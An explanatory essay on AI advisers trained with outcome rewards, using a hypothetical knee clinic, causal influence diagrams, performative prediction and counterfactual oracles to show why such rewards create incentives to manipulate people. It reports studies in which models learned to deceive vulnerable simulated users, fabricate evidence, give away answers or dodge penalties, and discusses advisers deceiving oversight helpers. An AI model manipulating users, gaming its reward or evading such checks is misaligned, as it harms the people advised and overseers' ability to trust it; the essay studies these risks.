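# Legitimate influence and manipulation when an AI's advice is rewarded for its results

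## An AI adviser rewarded for what happens after its advice

An AI adviser is an AI system that makes recommendations but leaves the choice to someone else. People ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, whether a symptom needs a doctor, how to study for an exam or what to say to an employer, and then they act on the answer or ignore it. Developers shape those answers partly by reinforcement learning, in which the system produces many answers, each one receives a number called a reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The advice the system learns to give therefore depends on what determines the reward.

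An AI adviser's reward can depend on someone's opinion of its answer or on what happened afterward, such as whether the patient recovered, the student passed or the code worked. An outcome reward is a training signal or payment computed from events after the advice. Outcome rewards are attractive because people seek advice to get results.

Advice produces results only by changing what people believe, want, trust or do. "Influence" is a neutral term for any such change, compared with giving no advice. An adviser forbidden to influence anyone would be useless. But a reward based on results rises just as much when the adviser gets them through pressure, false certainty or a dependence it has cultivated. Human advisers paid on commission present the same problem. It is more acute with an AI adviser because training searches through huge numbers of possible answers for whatever raises the score,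 and can produce these kinds of influence without anyone intending them.

### Approval and outcome

Chatbot developers have mostly trained their models to win human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters read answers and mark the better ones, and the model's reward is based on those choices. The raters don't see what happens to the person who acts on an answer.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) call rewards that raters assign before seeing the results of advice "human prejudgement", and argue that they limit what a system can learn. A system trained this way cannot discover a strategy that its raters underrate. If the raters believe that a sore knee needs rest, they will mark down advice to exercise, even when exercise would have helped. The problem gets worse as the system's advice surpasses the raters' own knowledge, and in some fields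 nobody can check advice by reading it.

Their alternative is "grounded rewards", signals that come from the world after the system has acted. A health assistant could earn its reward from the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity levels, and a language tutor from the user's exam results. They also count users' own reports if these describe a consequence, such as how a cake tasted, how tired the exercise left them or how much a headache hurts. The distinction between reporting an outcome ("my headache has gone") and expressing approval ("good answer") is finer than it looks, because the same person gives both to the same adviser after the same conversation.

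Silver and Sutton also sketch how a user might set the goal. If the user asks to get fitter, a neural network selects the relevant signals and combines them into a reward, and the user's later reports of satisfaction are used to correct the combination if it works badly. The adviser could also plan ahead by predicting how a recommendation would change the user's heart rate and what the user would say next. Silver and Sutton concede that systems acting alone over long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that correcting the reward by trial and error is not guaranteed to work. They do not dwell on the fact that the final safeguard is the user's expressed satisfaction, which an adviser in constant conversation with the user can also change.

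Developers have their own reasons to look beyond whether users approve of an answer. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable. The company wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It did not announce in the post that it would train ChatGPT on those measures. It named two signs of success: people leave having done what they came for, and they come back daily, weekly or monthly. The second is ambiguous because people return to an adviser that helps them, but also to one they can no longer do without.

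### Tutors, a coding assistant and a therapy app

Researchers have gone furthest with outcome rewards in teaching, because tests supply a ready-made outcome. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor on whether its student, another language model, could solve the problem after the dialogue. The tutor could raise this score by giving away the solution, so they added a penalty for doing so. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) used two training signals, the predicted correctness of the student's next reply and a language model's rating of the teaching. *StudentSim* (2026) applies the idea to chess, rewarding the tutor for the quality of the move a simulated student makes after reading its guidance. The advice can also go to a working AI agent, as in *Training Advisors for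 LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), where the agent followed most of the advice exactly or in part.

The most instructive of these experiments is an attempt to repair the measurement itself. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, first record how often the simulated student solves a given problem with no help. The tutor then discusses a similar problem with the student. For the test, the researchers hide everything the tutor wrote, so that the student faces the first problem with only its own side of the conversation as notes. If the success rate was *p* before the lesson and *q* after it, an improvement earns

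(*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*),

which is the gain as a share of the room for improvement (the full reward also includes a discount for long-winded tutoring). A rise from 50% to 60% scores 0.2. Two further checks guard the reward: a tutor that states something false, or hands over the solution, gets a fixed penalty instead.

The hidden-notes test did not stop giveaways by itself. When the researchers removed the two checks, the tutor gave away the solution in 61% of dialogues, against 31% with them, and the measured learning gain was nearly the same (0.23 against 0.25). Giving away the answer no longer raised the tutor's reward, but it didn't lower it either, so training did not discourage it. The comparison used one training run per condition, the smallest model, and a language model as the student, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, though the explanation is more believable.

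Training changed the tutor's behavior in ways that nobody had written into the reward. Requests that the student justify a step rose from 9.0% of the tutor's moves to 21.8%, which teachers would welcome. But the tutor stopped setting independent work. Independent work helps students over several problems, and each training dialogue contained only one, so the benefit came after measurement had ended. An outcome reward covers only the outcomes within the period it measures, which here excluded whether the student would still need a tutor a month later.

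Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools and analysed 770 students (*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*). All the students had the same chatbot. For half of them, a reinforcement-learning algorithm chose the difficulty of the next practice problem from its running estimate of what the student knew. The other half worked through a fixed sequence. The first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken in person and without AI. This is good evidence that optimizing for learning can help people. It is little evidence about persuasion, because the algorithm did not control what the chatbot said, and choosing among four levels of difficulty gave it little opportunity to persuade students of anything.

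Commercial systems already learn from live users. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, trains its coding model Composer on how users respond to its output. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on real traffic, the rate at which the model's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Composer writes code as well as discussing it, but one of its failures was in its role as an adviser. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Clarifying questions look like good practice, and the team noticed the problem only because they were monitoring how often the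 model made edits. They then changed the reward.

Health is the field where users' reports matter most. Slingshot AI says in *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy* that reinforcement learning adapts its therapy app, Ash, using "immediate and longer-term signals" from conversations, but it does not specify the signals. In *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*, a study co-written by Slingshot staff, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 users, whose scores on a standard depression questionnaire fell by 0.80 standard deviations. The users filled in the questionnaires inside the app, and there was no control group, so the fall combines any effect of Ash with ordinary recovery and any change in how users described themselves. The study also asked users whether they would like Ash to be proud of them. Users who would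 like that have a motive to report progress. Nothing in the study suggests that Slingshot trains Ash on these questionnaires, but a developer who did so would be rewarding an adviser for what the people it advises report to it.

### The knee example

In a hypothetical clinic, an AI adviser recommends either surgery or physiotherapy to patients with a damaged knee. Half the patients are type A, for whom surgery succeeds 80% of the time and physiotherapy 50%. The other half are type B, for whom surgery succeeds 40% of the time and physiotherapy 70%. The adviser can tell which type a patient is, but the patient can't.

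Without advice the patients choose at random. Type A patients then succeed 65% of the time and type B patients 55%, which makes 60% overall. If every patient had the right treatment the figure would be 75%. Suppose a share *f* of patients follows correct advice and the rest go on choosing at random. The success rate is then

0.75*f* + 0.60(1 − *f*) = 0.60 + 0.15*f*.

The adviser's reward is the share of patients who say, some months later, that the treatment worked.

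| What the adviser does | Share who follow | Knees that recover | Success that patients report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no advice | – | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gives honest advice with caveats | 0.70 | 0.705 | 0.705 |
| Overstates its certainty | 0.95 | 0.7425 | 0.7425 |
| Gives honest advice that everyone follows | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gives honest advice with caveats and talks patients into calling a bad knee good | 0.70 | 0.705 | 0.805 |

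An adviser can improve results by helping patients make better choices. An honest adviser tells a type A patient that surgery works for about four in five people with that type of knee. Seven in ten patients follow this kind of advice, and the success rate rises from 0.60 to 0.705. The whole gain comes from patients getting the treatment that suits them, so there is no good reason to object to rewarding it.

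**More compliance.** Now the adviser drops the caveat and promises that the treatment will work. Its recommendation is the same, but 95% of patients follow it, and the success rate rises to 0.7425. This gain is also real, since almost four more patients in every hundred recover. But all hundred hear a false promise, and about 24 of them follow the advice and get a treatment that fails. Some people will think the extra recoveries justify the false promise. The adviser's reward rises whether or not the promise counts as manipulation, which depends on the account of manipulation one accepts.

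**Changed reports.** The adviser can also persuade patients whose knees are still bad to report success. It can suggest that some stiffness is normal, that other people fare worse, or that this is what success looks like. If it persuades about a third of these patients, reported success rises by 0.10, and an adviser whose advice is otherwise honest scores 0.805. An adviser that doesn't influence the reports can score at most 0.75, even if its advice is perfect and every patient follows it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour with a related reward, users' feedback on the conversation. Models learned to manipulate and deceive simulated users, and to identify the vulnerable ones even when these were only 2% of the total. When the simulated user acted on the advice before giving feedback,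 the model learned to encourage harmful actions that would improve the later ratings.

**Changed wants.** In a variant of the example, suppose one type A patient in five knows the odds and would still rather live with a stiff knee than have surgery. Left alone, these patients choose physiotherapy, which gives them a 50% chance of success. If the adviser persuades them to have surgery, their chance rises to 80%. They are a tenth of the clinic's patients, so if everyone else follows honest advice, persuading them raises overall success from 0.72 to 0.75. They were not missing any information, and physiotherapy was the better decision by the standards they brought to the clinic, but the adviser can expect less reward when they refuse surgery.

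Steering is influence chosen because it brings about the rewarded result, whether or not it improves the decision by the user's own standards. A developer who watches only the score cannot tell how much of a rise comes from steering, because a better diagnosis and a bolder tone both raise it. Better measurement would solve part of this problem. If a surgeon who had never heard the advice examined every knee, the 0.10 gain from changed reports would disappear, but the gains from false certainty and from overcoming refusals would remain, because those knees really are better.

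## Why an outcome reward cannot forbid influence

Neither better measurement nor a more carefully written outcome reward removes what the adviser gains from false certainty and from overcoming refusals. Advice affects the outcome only through the person who hears it, so any reward that depends on the adviser's effect on the outcome also depends on the adviser's effect on that person. Causal diagrams make this argument exact.

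### The adviser's diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. It has decision nodes for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for the reward the agent maximizes, and chance nodes for everything else that matters. An arrow means one variable affects another, and an arrow into a decision node means the agent knows that variable when it chooses. Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people choose well. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict what a machine-learning system will do when developers train it on a given objective.

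*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) contains one of the earliest examples, an adviser that recommends a calorie intake and is rewarded for the user's fitness. The user's physical activity is a chance node that the system can't observe, so it relies on a step count. The diagram has a single node for the recommendation and the intake, as if users ate exactly what the system told them to. That simplification is reasonable for studying what the system needs to know, but it leaves out the recommendation's influence on what the user chooses to eat.

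With the person put back, the main path in the knee clinic is

advice → beliefs → choice → outcome → reward.

Advice is the decision node, reward is the utility node, and the three nodes between them are chance nodes. The type of knee is a fourth chance node. It has an arrow to the outcome, because each type responds better to a different treatment, and an arrow to the advice, because the adviser can tell the types apart.

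### The control incentive

An agent has an instrumental control incentive, or control incentive for short, over a variable when changing that variable is a way to change its reward. To test for one, start from the best available advice. Then give the variable the value that some other advice would have produced, and leave every other effect of the best advice in place. If the expected reward changes, the agent has a control incentive over the variable. In symbols, there is a control incentive over *X* when, for every optimal policy,

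E(*U*[*X*(*d*)] | *c*) ≠ E(*U* | *c*).

Here *c* is what the agent knows when it chooses, *U* is its reward, and *X*(*d*) is the value *X* would take if the agent chose *d*. A policy is a rule for choosing based on *c*. An earlier version of the work, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), states explicitly that the inequality need only hold for some *d*.

Suppose the adviser can only recommend surgery or physiotherapy, with honest caveats, and 70% of patients follow the recommendation while the rest choose at random. For a type A patient, the best advice is surgery, and the chance of success is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.755. If we replace the patient's choice with the one they would have made had the adviser recommended physiotherapy, the chance falls to 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.545. The adviser therefore has a control incentive over the choice. It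 also has one over the patient's beliefs, with the same two chances of success, because in this diagram advice affects the choice only through beliefs.

Everitt and colleagues prove that the graph alone determines where such incentives can arise. A diagram with one decision "admits" a control incentive over *X* exactly when a directed path runs from the decision to a utility node through *X*. Without such a path, either the advice cannot affect *X* or *X* cannot affect the reward, so the two sides of the formula are equal. They also show how to choose numbers that make the two sides differ in any diagram that has such a path. "Admits" therefore means that the incentive is possible. If surgery and physiotherapy worked equally well for everyone, the path would still be there, but the adviser would gain nothing by changing the choice.

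An outcome reward gives the adviser no incentive to change things that don't affect the reward, even if its advice changes them as a side effect. For example, good advice may lengthen the surgeon's waiting list, but the adviser gains nothing from a longer list if the list affects neither recovery nor reports.

A developer can remove the adviser's incentive to influence patients' beliefs and choices by making its reward independent of how its advice affects them. One way is to reward the adviser according to an estimate of how its patients would have done without advice. That estimate is 0.60 whatever the adviser tells them, so an excellent diagnosis, a false promise and a page of gibberish all earn the same reward, and training does not favor the diagnosis.

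Cutting one path from an AI's actions to its reward is less drastic when another remains. *Agent Incentives* describes a system that is rewarded for clicks on the posts it recommends. A user may click on a post because it suits their opinions or because the system has changed those opinions. If the developer instead rewards the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, the system loses its incentive to change opinions but still has a reason to find suitable posts. The knee adviser can't operate on anyone, so its only path to reward is through its influence on the patient. The most a developer can do is block some effects on the patient and keep others. Path-specific objectives aim to do this, but they require a way to tell the effects apart.

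### Other paths to the same reward

The diagram so far contains only beliefs about the treatments. A fuller one has at least four more paths.

| Path from advice to reward | What the adviser could do in the clinic |
|---|---|
| Through trust, then choice | Win a patient's confidence so that the next recommendation goes unchecked |
| Through wants, then choice | Persuade a patient who would rather live with a stiff knee to want surgery |
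| Through reports | Talk a patient into calling a bad knee good |
| Through outside events, then outcome | Publish forecasts that lead physiotherapists to spend more time on its patients |

Outside events include cases in which a prediction helps make itself true, such as when a respected system forecasts a bankruptcy and investors panic. The trust path usually depends on how far into the future the reward extends. *MONA* (2025) applies the graphical criterion to a sequence of actions and shows that an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward. The short-sighted training method it proposes limits this incentive to the immediate state, the immediate reward and an overseer's approval. An adviser trained this way would not gain from trust that increases its reward only in later consultations, but it could still gain from influencing the overseer's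 approval.

The reward rises by the same amount whichever path the adviser uses. Suppose better explanations raise the share of patients who follow honest advice from 70% to 90%, which raises the reward by 0.03. False promises that raise the share by the same amount also raise the reward by 0.03. Persuading a tenth of the disappointed patients to report success adds about 0.03 as well. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a simpler case, a video recommender that earns 1 whenever the user watches. It earns 1 every time, whether it shows people something they like or something addictive.

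In practice, a model may learn one way of earning the reward more easily than another. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from London's Old Bailey. A larger model played the juror, and the prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the rise in the juror's stated probability of convicting. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easier to spot. With a juror who started at 10%, training raised the average shift in that probability from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of the two main models. The number of fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The researchers also compared 42 persuasive strategies across 8,800 exchanges. Fabrication was among those most strongly associated with a large shift, but logical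 appeals were also associated with larger shifts.

The experiment rewarded this prosecutor only for being believed, whether or not the defendant was guilty. An adviser rewarded when patients' knees recover would lose reward by inventing evidence for the wrong treatment, so the experiment probably overstates how much such an adviser would fabricate. But the adviser would still gain reward by inventing evidence for the right treatment.

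### What the criterion leaves open

A system may have an incentive to manipulate people and never act on it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists several reasons, including too little data, too little training, and training that settles on a suboptimal strategy. A language model can also manipulate people without any incentive to do so, because it has learned to imitate manipulative text.

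*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that an incentive has no effect unless it enters the agent's decision problem, however anyone describes it. Tests of frontier models in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) are consistent with this. Prompts that merely restated a goal the model already had barely changed its behavior, unlike incentives built into the task's payoffs. Rewarding a chatbot for patients' recoveries during training therefore creates the incentive described here, while writing "your aim is the patient's recovery" into its instructions probably does little to create it.

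Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that the criterion doesn't measure how strong an incentive is and that it requires the causal structure to be known. The diagram shows both honest advice and changing reports as paths, although they can add different amounts to the clinic's reward. Honest advice can add at most 0.15. Changing reports could add up to 0.295 on top of honest advice with caveats, because that is the share of patients whose treatment fails.

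It is harder to decide what the nodes should be. Suppose a patient thinks surgery isn't worth it, then changes her mind after the adviser describes in detail how earlier patients live now. One researcher might record a corrected belief about life after surgery, and another a changed want. Carroll and colleagues warn that the boundaries between beliefs and preferences are unclear even to people, and that an AI system may represent a person in some other way. This ambiguity matters a great deal to a developer who wants to permit changes in belief and rule out changes in wants, but much less to the basic argument, since any division of her mind leaves some part of it on the path from advice to outcome.

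### A penalty on all influence

The obvious fix is to keep the outcome reward and charge the adviser for influencing people. Suppose the developer deducts *k* for each treatment or report that differs from what it would have been without advice. Half the patients who follow honest advice would have picked the recommended treatment anyway, so if a share *f* follows it, the advice changes the treatment of *f*/2. Each of these patients gains 0.30 in the chance of success. The average reward per patient is

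0.60 + (0.30 − *k*) × *f*/2.

If *k* is below 0.30, the adviser's reward still rises when more patients comply, so it still has an incentive to make false promises. If *k* is above 0.30, the adviser does best by recommending nothing. No value of *k* discourages the false certainty while preserving the honest advice.

Changed reports make matters worse. Turning a reported failure into a reported success adds a full 1 to the reward, against 0.30 for a better treatment, so talking patients round stays profitable until *k* reaches 1. With *k* = 0.4 the results are these:

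| What the adviser does | Reward before penalty | Changes per patient | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no advice | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Gives honest advice with caveats | 0.705 | 0.35 | 0.565 |
| Gives honest advice that everyone follows | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Gives no advice on treatment, but talks one patient in ten into calling a bad knee good | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.66 |

The best advice ranks last because it changes the most decisions. The surgeon's examination would fix the problem in the bottom row, but good advice would still rank below silence.

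Carroll and colleagues object on similar grounds to classing all intentional influence as manipulation. A system that chooses the order of maths exercises so that students learn more has an incentive to change what they believe, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. People can also ask to be influenced in this way.

Limiting influence instead of penalizing it has the same defect. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who obeys an adviser some fraction of the time, and proves that capping this fraction limits how much the adviser can harm someone who otherwise follows their own best plan. He notes that the cap also limits helpful influence. In the clinic, an adviser that always recommended the wrong treatment would lower the success rate by 0.15*f*, the same amount that a good adviser adds. Capping *f* at 0.2 therefore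 limits both the possible harm and the possible benefit to 0.03.

A penalty can even create a new reason to interfere. Ward, Everitt and colleagues consider a recommender that is penalized when its user's preferences differ from what they would have been without it. The reward still depends on the user's preferences, so the control incentive remains, and the recommender now gains by keeping the user from developing new interests.

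More selective penalties do better. Wei and colleagues got their best balance of persuasiveness and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable strategies, a few clean demonstrations and penalties for listed kinds of misconduct, such as fabrication and threats. But these penalties did not come from the outcome reward. Someone had to write the list, and another model had to recognize each kind of misconduct on it.

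### A helper who warns the patient

A developer could also leave the reward unchanged and help the patient. In scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising capable AI systems, a second AI system advises the person who rates the first. It might point out that a summary omits something or that an answer plays on the rater's feelings. In the clinic, it could warn patients that "some stiffness is normal" is a poor reason to call a treatment a success.

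Suppose the warnings mean that the adviser can persuade only a tenth of disappointed patients instead of a third. Its gain from persuading them falls from 0.10 to 0.03, which is a worthwhile reduction but still leaves a gain. Ward and colleagues explain that the control incentive remains because the person's judgement still lies on the path from the system's behavior to its reward. The helper's warnings now lie on a path to the reward as well, which gives the adviser an incentive to deceive the helper. Letting the helper inspect the adviser's internal workings adds an incentive to disguise them.

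If changing people's minds is hard enough, a system may never learn to do it in a way that increases its reward. But training will also favor any manipulation that the helper fails to notice, so this protection lasts only as long as the helper can detect the adviser's manipulation. It is an open question whether a weaker system can do this when the adviser is stronger.

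## Why limiting an AI to advice does not remove the incentive

The knee clinic's adviser can't operate on anyone or book an appointment. This limit protects people in several ways, but the adviser is still rewarded for the results of its advice. Some writers have treated this kind of limit as a safeguard in itself, because an AI system that only answers questions leaves people to decide what happens.

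### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for advice-only AI in 2012, in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the argument. He defined an "agent" as a system that calculates which action would maximize some quantity and then takes that action. A "tool" does the same calculation but displays the result, along with the likely effects and the other options that scored well. For example, Google Maps scores routes and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings, and the program has no incentive to trick anyone into taking a particular road.

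Karnofsky distinguished tools from oracles. Both only answer questions, but an oracle has a goal of its own, which its builders hope to keep in check. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute had argued that any powerful question-answering system needs goals, if only to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this argument vague and replied that ordinary software searches through options well without an overall goal.

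Karnofsky's defense of tools depends on the tool having finished maximizing by the time it displays a result. A navigation tool compares routes and displays the best one, but it isn't rewarded for what the driver does next. If a tool is rewarded for outcomes, training favors whichever display leads to the best results, including how the summary is worded. An adviser trained on patients' recoveries is therefore not a tool in Karnofsky's sense, even though it only produces text.

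A developer who avoids outcome rewards still has to decide what makes a summary "user-friendly". Scoring the AI on approval encourages flattery. Even if the AI is scored on how accurately patients foresee their own future, it can raise its score by giving a gloomy forecast that discourages the patient and so comes true.

### Fewer actions, the same reward

An AI system that can act chooses whichever action maximizes its expected reward. If its developer limits it to giving advice, it chooses whichever message maximizes the same expected reward. The limit narrows the system's options but does not change what it is rewarded for, and it can now raise its reward only by influencing the person who reads the message.

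Limiting the system to advice can even make persuasion more valuable. Suppose the clinic let the system assign treatments, though few patients would prefer this. Every patient would get the suitable treatment, 75% would recover, and a false promise about the treatment would add nothing. When the same system can only advise, replacing its honest caveats with false certainty raises the success rate by 3.75 percentage points.

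Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which the essayist Gwern summarizes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, warns that an oracle could manipulate users into asking easier questions, or give answers that make the world simpler to predict. Bostrom also doubted that very capable tools would stay tools, because a program that searches hard enough for a solution may start to plan how to search. He thought it might then be better to build an agent openly, so that its programmers could see which criteria determined its output. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) endorses an argument from 2012 that isolating an oracle guarantees little if its aims conflict with its users' interests.

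### What the user's veto protects

Limiting an AI to advice is still worthwhile because it gives people protections that don't depend on what the system is rewarded for. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and might come up with two plans, killing everyone and curing every disease. A person who reads both will reject the first, whereas an agent might carry it out. Advice also takes effect slowly, so a patient who is told to have surgery usually has weeks to ask someone else. Finally, advice leaves a record. The clinic's false promise would appear word for word in a transcript, where an auditor could compare it with the real 80% success rate.

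A veto stops only the recommendations that the user recognizes as bad. The clinic's patients don't know which type of knee they have, and 95% of those who hear the false promise go along with it. Gwern expects people to check less as they come to trust a system more. He also credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with observing that a summary may leave out a plan's drawback or frame the plan as attractively as possible.

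Gwern also argues that competition will remove the veto. If a person accounts for half the time a process takes, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed of the process, so firms will want to remove the person. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, human choices once improved on the program's, but by about 2007, on Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, by contrast expects specialized tools to win out economically. The dispute matters less in medicine, where patients have to consent to treatment anyway, than in stock trading, where a one-second delay can be ruinous.

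### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A stricter version of the proposal forbids recommendations as well. The system only predicts, and people draw their own conclusions.

Predictions affect people too. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the applicant a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a prediction "performative" when it influences the outcome it is about. Some performative predictions make themselves false. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers fill it.

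In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that this effect made economic forecasting impossible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, recount the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in the 1950s. If the outcome responds to the published forecast without sudden jumps, and both are measured from 0 to 1, a graph of outcome against forecast must meet the diagonal where the two are equal. At least one forecast therefore comes true after everyone has read it, though it may not be the forecast that would have been right if nobody had read it.

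Suppose the clinic asks an AI to forecast whether patients will finish a course of exercises. Half the patients are keen, and 70% of them finish if they hear no forecast. The other half are reluctant, and 30% of them finish. A forecast above 50% encourages people and one below 50% discourages them, so that every ten points moves the true chance by two. A keen patient who hears the forecast *f* finishes with probability

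*p* = 0.70 + 0.20(*f* − 0.50).

For a reluctant patient, the figure is 0.30 instead of 0.70. The numbers fit an abstract example from Perdomo and colleagues, in which a biased coin's bias depends on the forecast. The AI is scored by the average squared error of its forecasts, with finishing counted as 1 and giving up as 0, and a lower score is better.

| Forecast for keen patients | Share who finish | Forecast for reluctant patients | Share who finish | Average squared error |
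|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (right if nobody hears it) | 74% | 30% | 26% | 0.1940 |
| 75% (comes true) | 75% | 25% | 25% | 0.1875 |
| 83% (lowest error) | 77% | 17% | 23% | 0.1833 |

The forecasts that score best in this example are false, and they score well because they push people toward the extremes, where outcomes are easier to predict. The effect is welcome for keen patients. But reluctant patients hear a forecast that is too pessimistic, and seven in a hundred of them give up exercises they would have finished without a forecast. The reward depends only on accuracy, not on whether anyone gets better, yet discouraging people still increases it.

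### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways to improve such a score. A forecaster can fit the world as it currently is, which they call learning, or move the world to where its forecasts fit better, which they call steering. If an old forecaster *φ* is in use and a developer replaces it with *θ*, the new error is

error of *θ* in the old world + (error of *θ* in the new world − error of *θ* in the old world).

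Learning lowers the first term and steering lowers the bracket. Suppose the clinic switches from the forecasts that come true (75% and 25%) to the ones with the lowest error (83% and 17%). If outcomes stayed as they were under the old forecasts, the error would rise from 0.1875 to 0.1944, so the new forecasts are a worse description of the clinic's patients. But steering lowers the error by 0.0111, so the total falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833.

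Whether training finds these forecasts depends on how the developer chooses among models. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) distinguishes ex-ante optimization, which fits a model to data already collected, from ex-post optimization, which chooses a model by how well it does once people have responded to it. A developer who repeatedly retrains the clinic's forecaster on the latest records moves its forecast for keen patients from 70% to 74%, then 74.8%, and on toward 75%, where the forecast comes true and retraining no longer changes it. A developer who tries several forecasters on live patients and keeps the one with the lowest error ends up at 83%.

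Hardt and colleagues note that the distinction applies to any objective, and an outcome reward is a clear case of ex-post optimization. YouTube moved to this kind of optimization when it switched from a system that predicted the next video to one trained by reinforcement learning. Gwern quotes the lead researcher explaining the benefit in a 2019 talk: "We can really lead the users toward a different state".

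A forecast can come true and still be a bad one. The bank's prediction may be exactly right about defaults that its own interest rates cause, and no later data would reveal the mistake. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a setting in which methods that look for self-consistent models settle on the one with the highest error. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a predictor can also have the highest possible error while passing demanding tests of calibration, which check that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. An auditor therefore can't rule out harmful influence by finding that an adviser's forecasts are well calibrated.

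### How much there is to gain from steering

A forecaster that nobody heeds can only learn. To measure how much room a firm has for steering, Hardt and colleagues define its performative power as

*P* = max over *f* of the average over people *u* of E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z_f*(*u*))].

Here *f* is something the firm could do, *z*(*u*) is a fact about person *u* now, and *z_f*(*u*) is the same fact if the firm did *f*. *P* is the largest average change the firm could cause. If the clinic's current service tells everyone 50%, the most extreme forecasts (100% and 0%) would move each patient's chance of finishing by 0.10, so *P* = 0.10. Hardt and colleagues prove that ex-post optimization can beat ex-ante optimization by at most *P* times a constant that depends on how sharply the error responds to changes in the data.

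In their model of a market, a monopoly has the most power, and personalization increases that power. Competition reduces it, and two firms with interchangeable services are enough to bring it to zero. That last result is too optimistic for advice, because it assumes that users know how each service affects them and switch accordingly. A patient who can't tell an honest forecast from an inflated one has no reason to switch. An AI adviser that tailors its answers to a patient who consults nobody else is close to a monopoly that personalizes its service.

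A company can also have power over people without persuading them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite experiments in which consistently ranking the top search result lower distorted its traffic by up to 66%. Using this figure and assumptions about where a shopping site's visitors come from, they estimate that Google could influence about 30% of the visits to a competitor just by reordering search results.

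### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, try to remove the gain from steering at its source. They assume the worst case, an AI of unlimited intelligence that would manipulate its users if manipulation paid. Their "counterfactual oracle" writes an answer and shuts down before anyone sees it. Usually people then read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits to see what happens and scores the prediction. The reward is

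*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the oracle's answer, and *S* is a scoring rule that gives the highest expected score to an honest estimate. The oracle can only earn a reward when no one has read its answer, so it gains nothing from an answer that changes people's behavior. Its best answer is what would happen if nobody read it, which for the clinic's keen patients is 70%.

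In one experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a prediction, the profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on predictions that were erased before anyone read them, but not on those people read. A forecaster rewarded for the accuracy of predictions people read could have forecast 10.5 for the same company, which would have raised its profit to exactly 10.5.

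Users sometimes need a prediction that turns out wrong because people acted on it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions of this kind. A flood warning, for example, should describe what will happen if nobody acts on it.

Advice is different because it is useful only if someone reads it. Suppose the clinic asks a counterfactual oracle which treatment a patient should have, and rewards it if the patient recovers. When the answer is erased, the patient never hears it and chooses at random, so every answer has the same expected reward. The same is true when a developer rewards the adviser on an estimate of how patients would do without advice.

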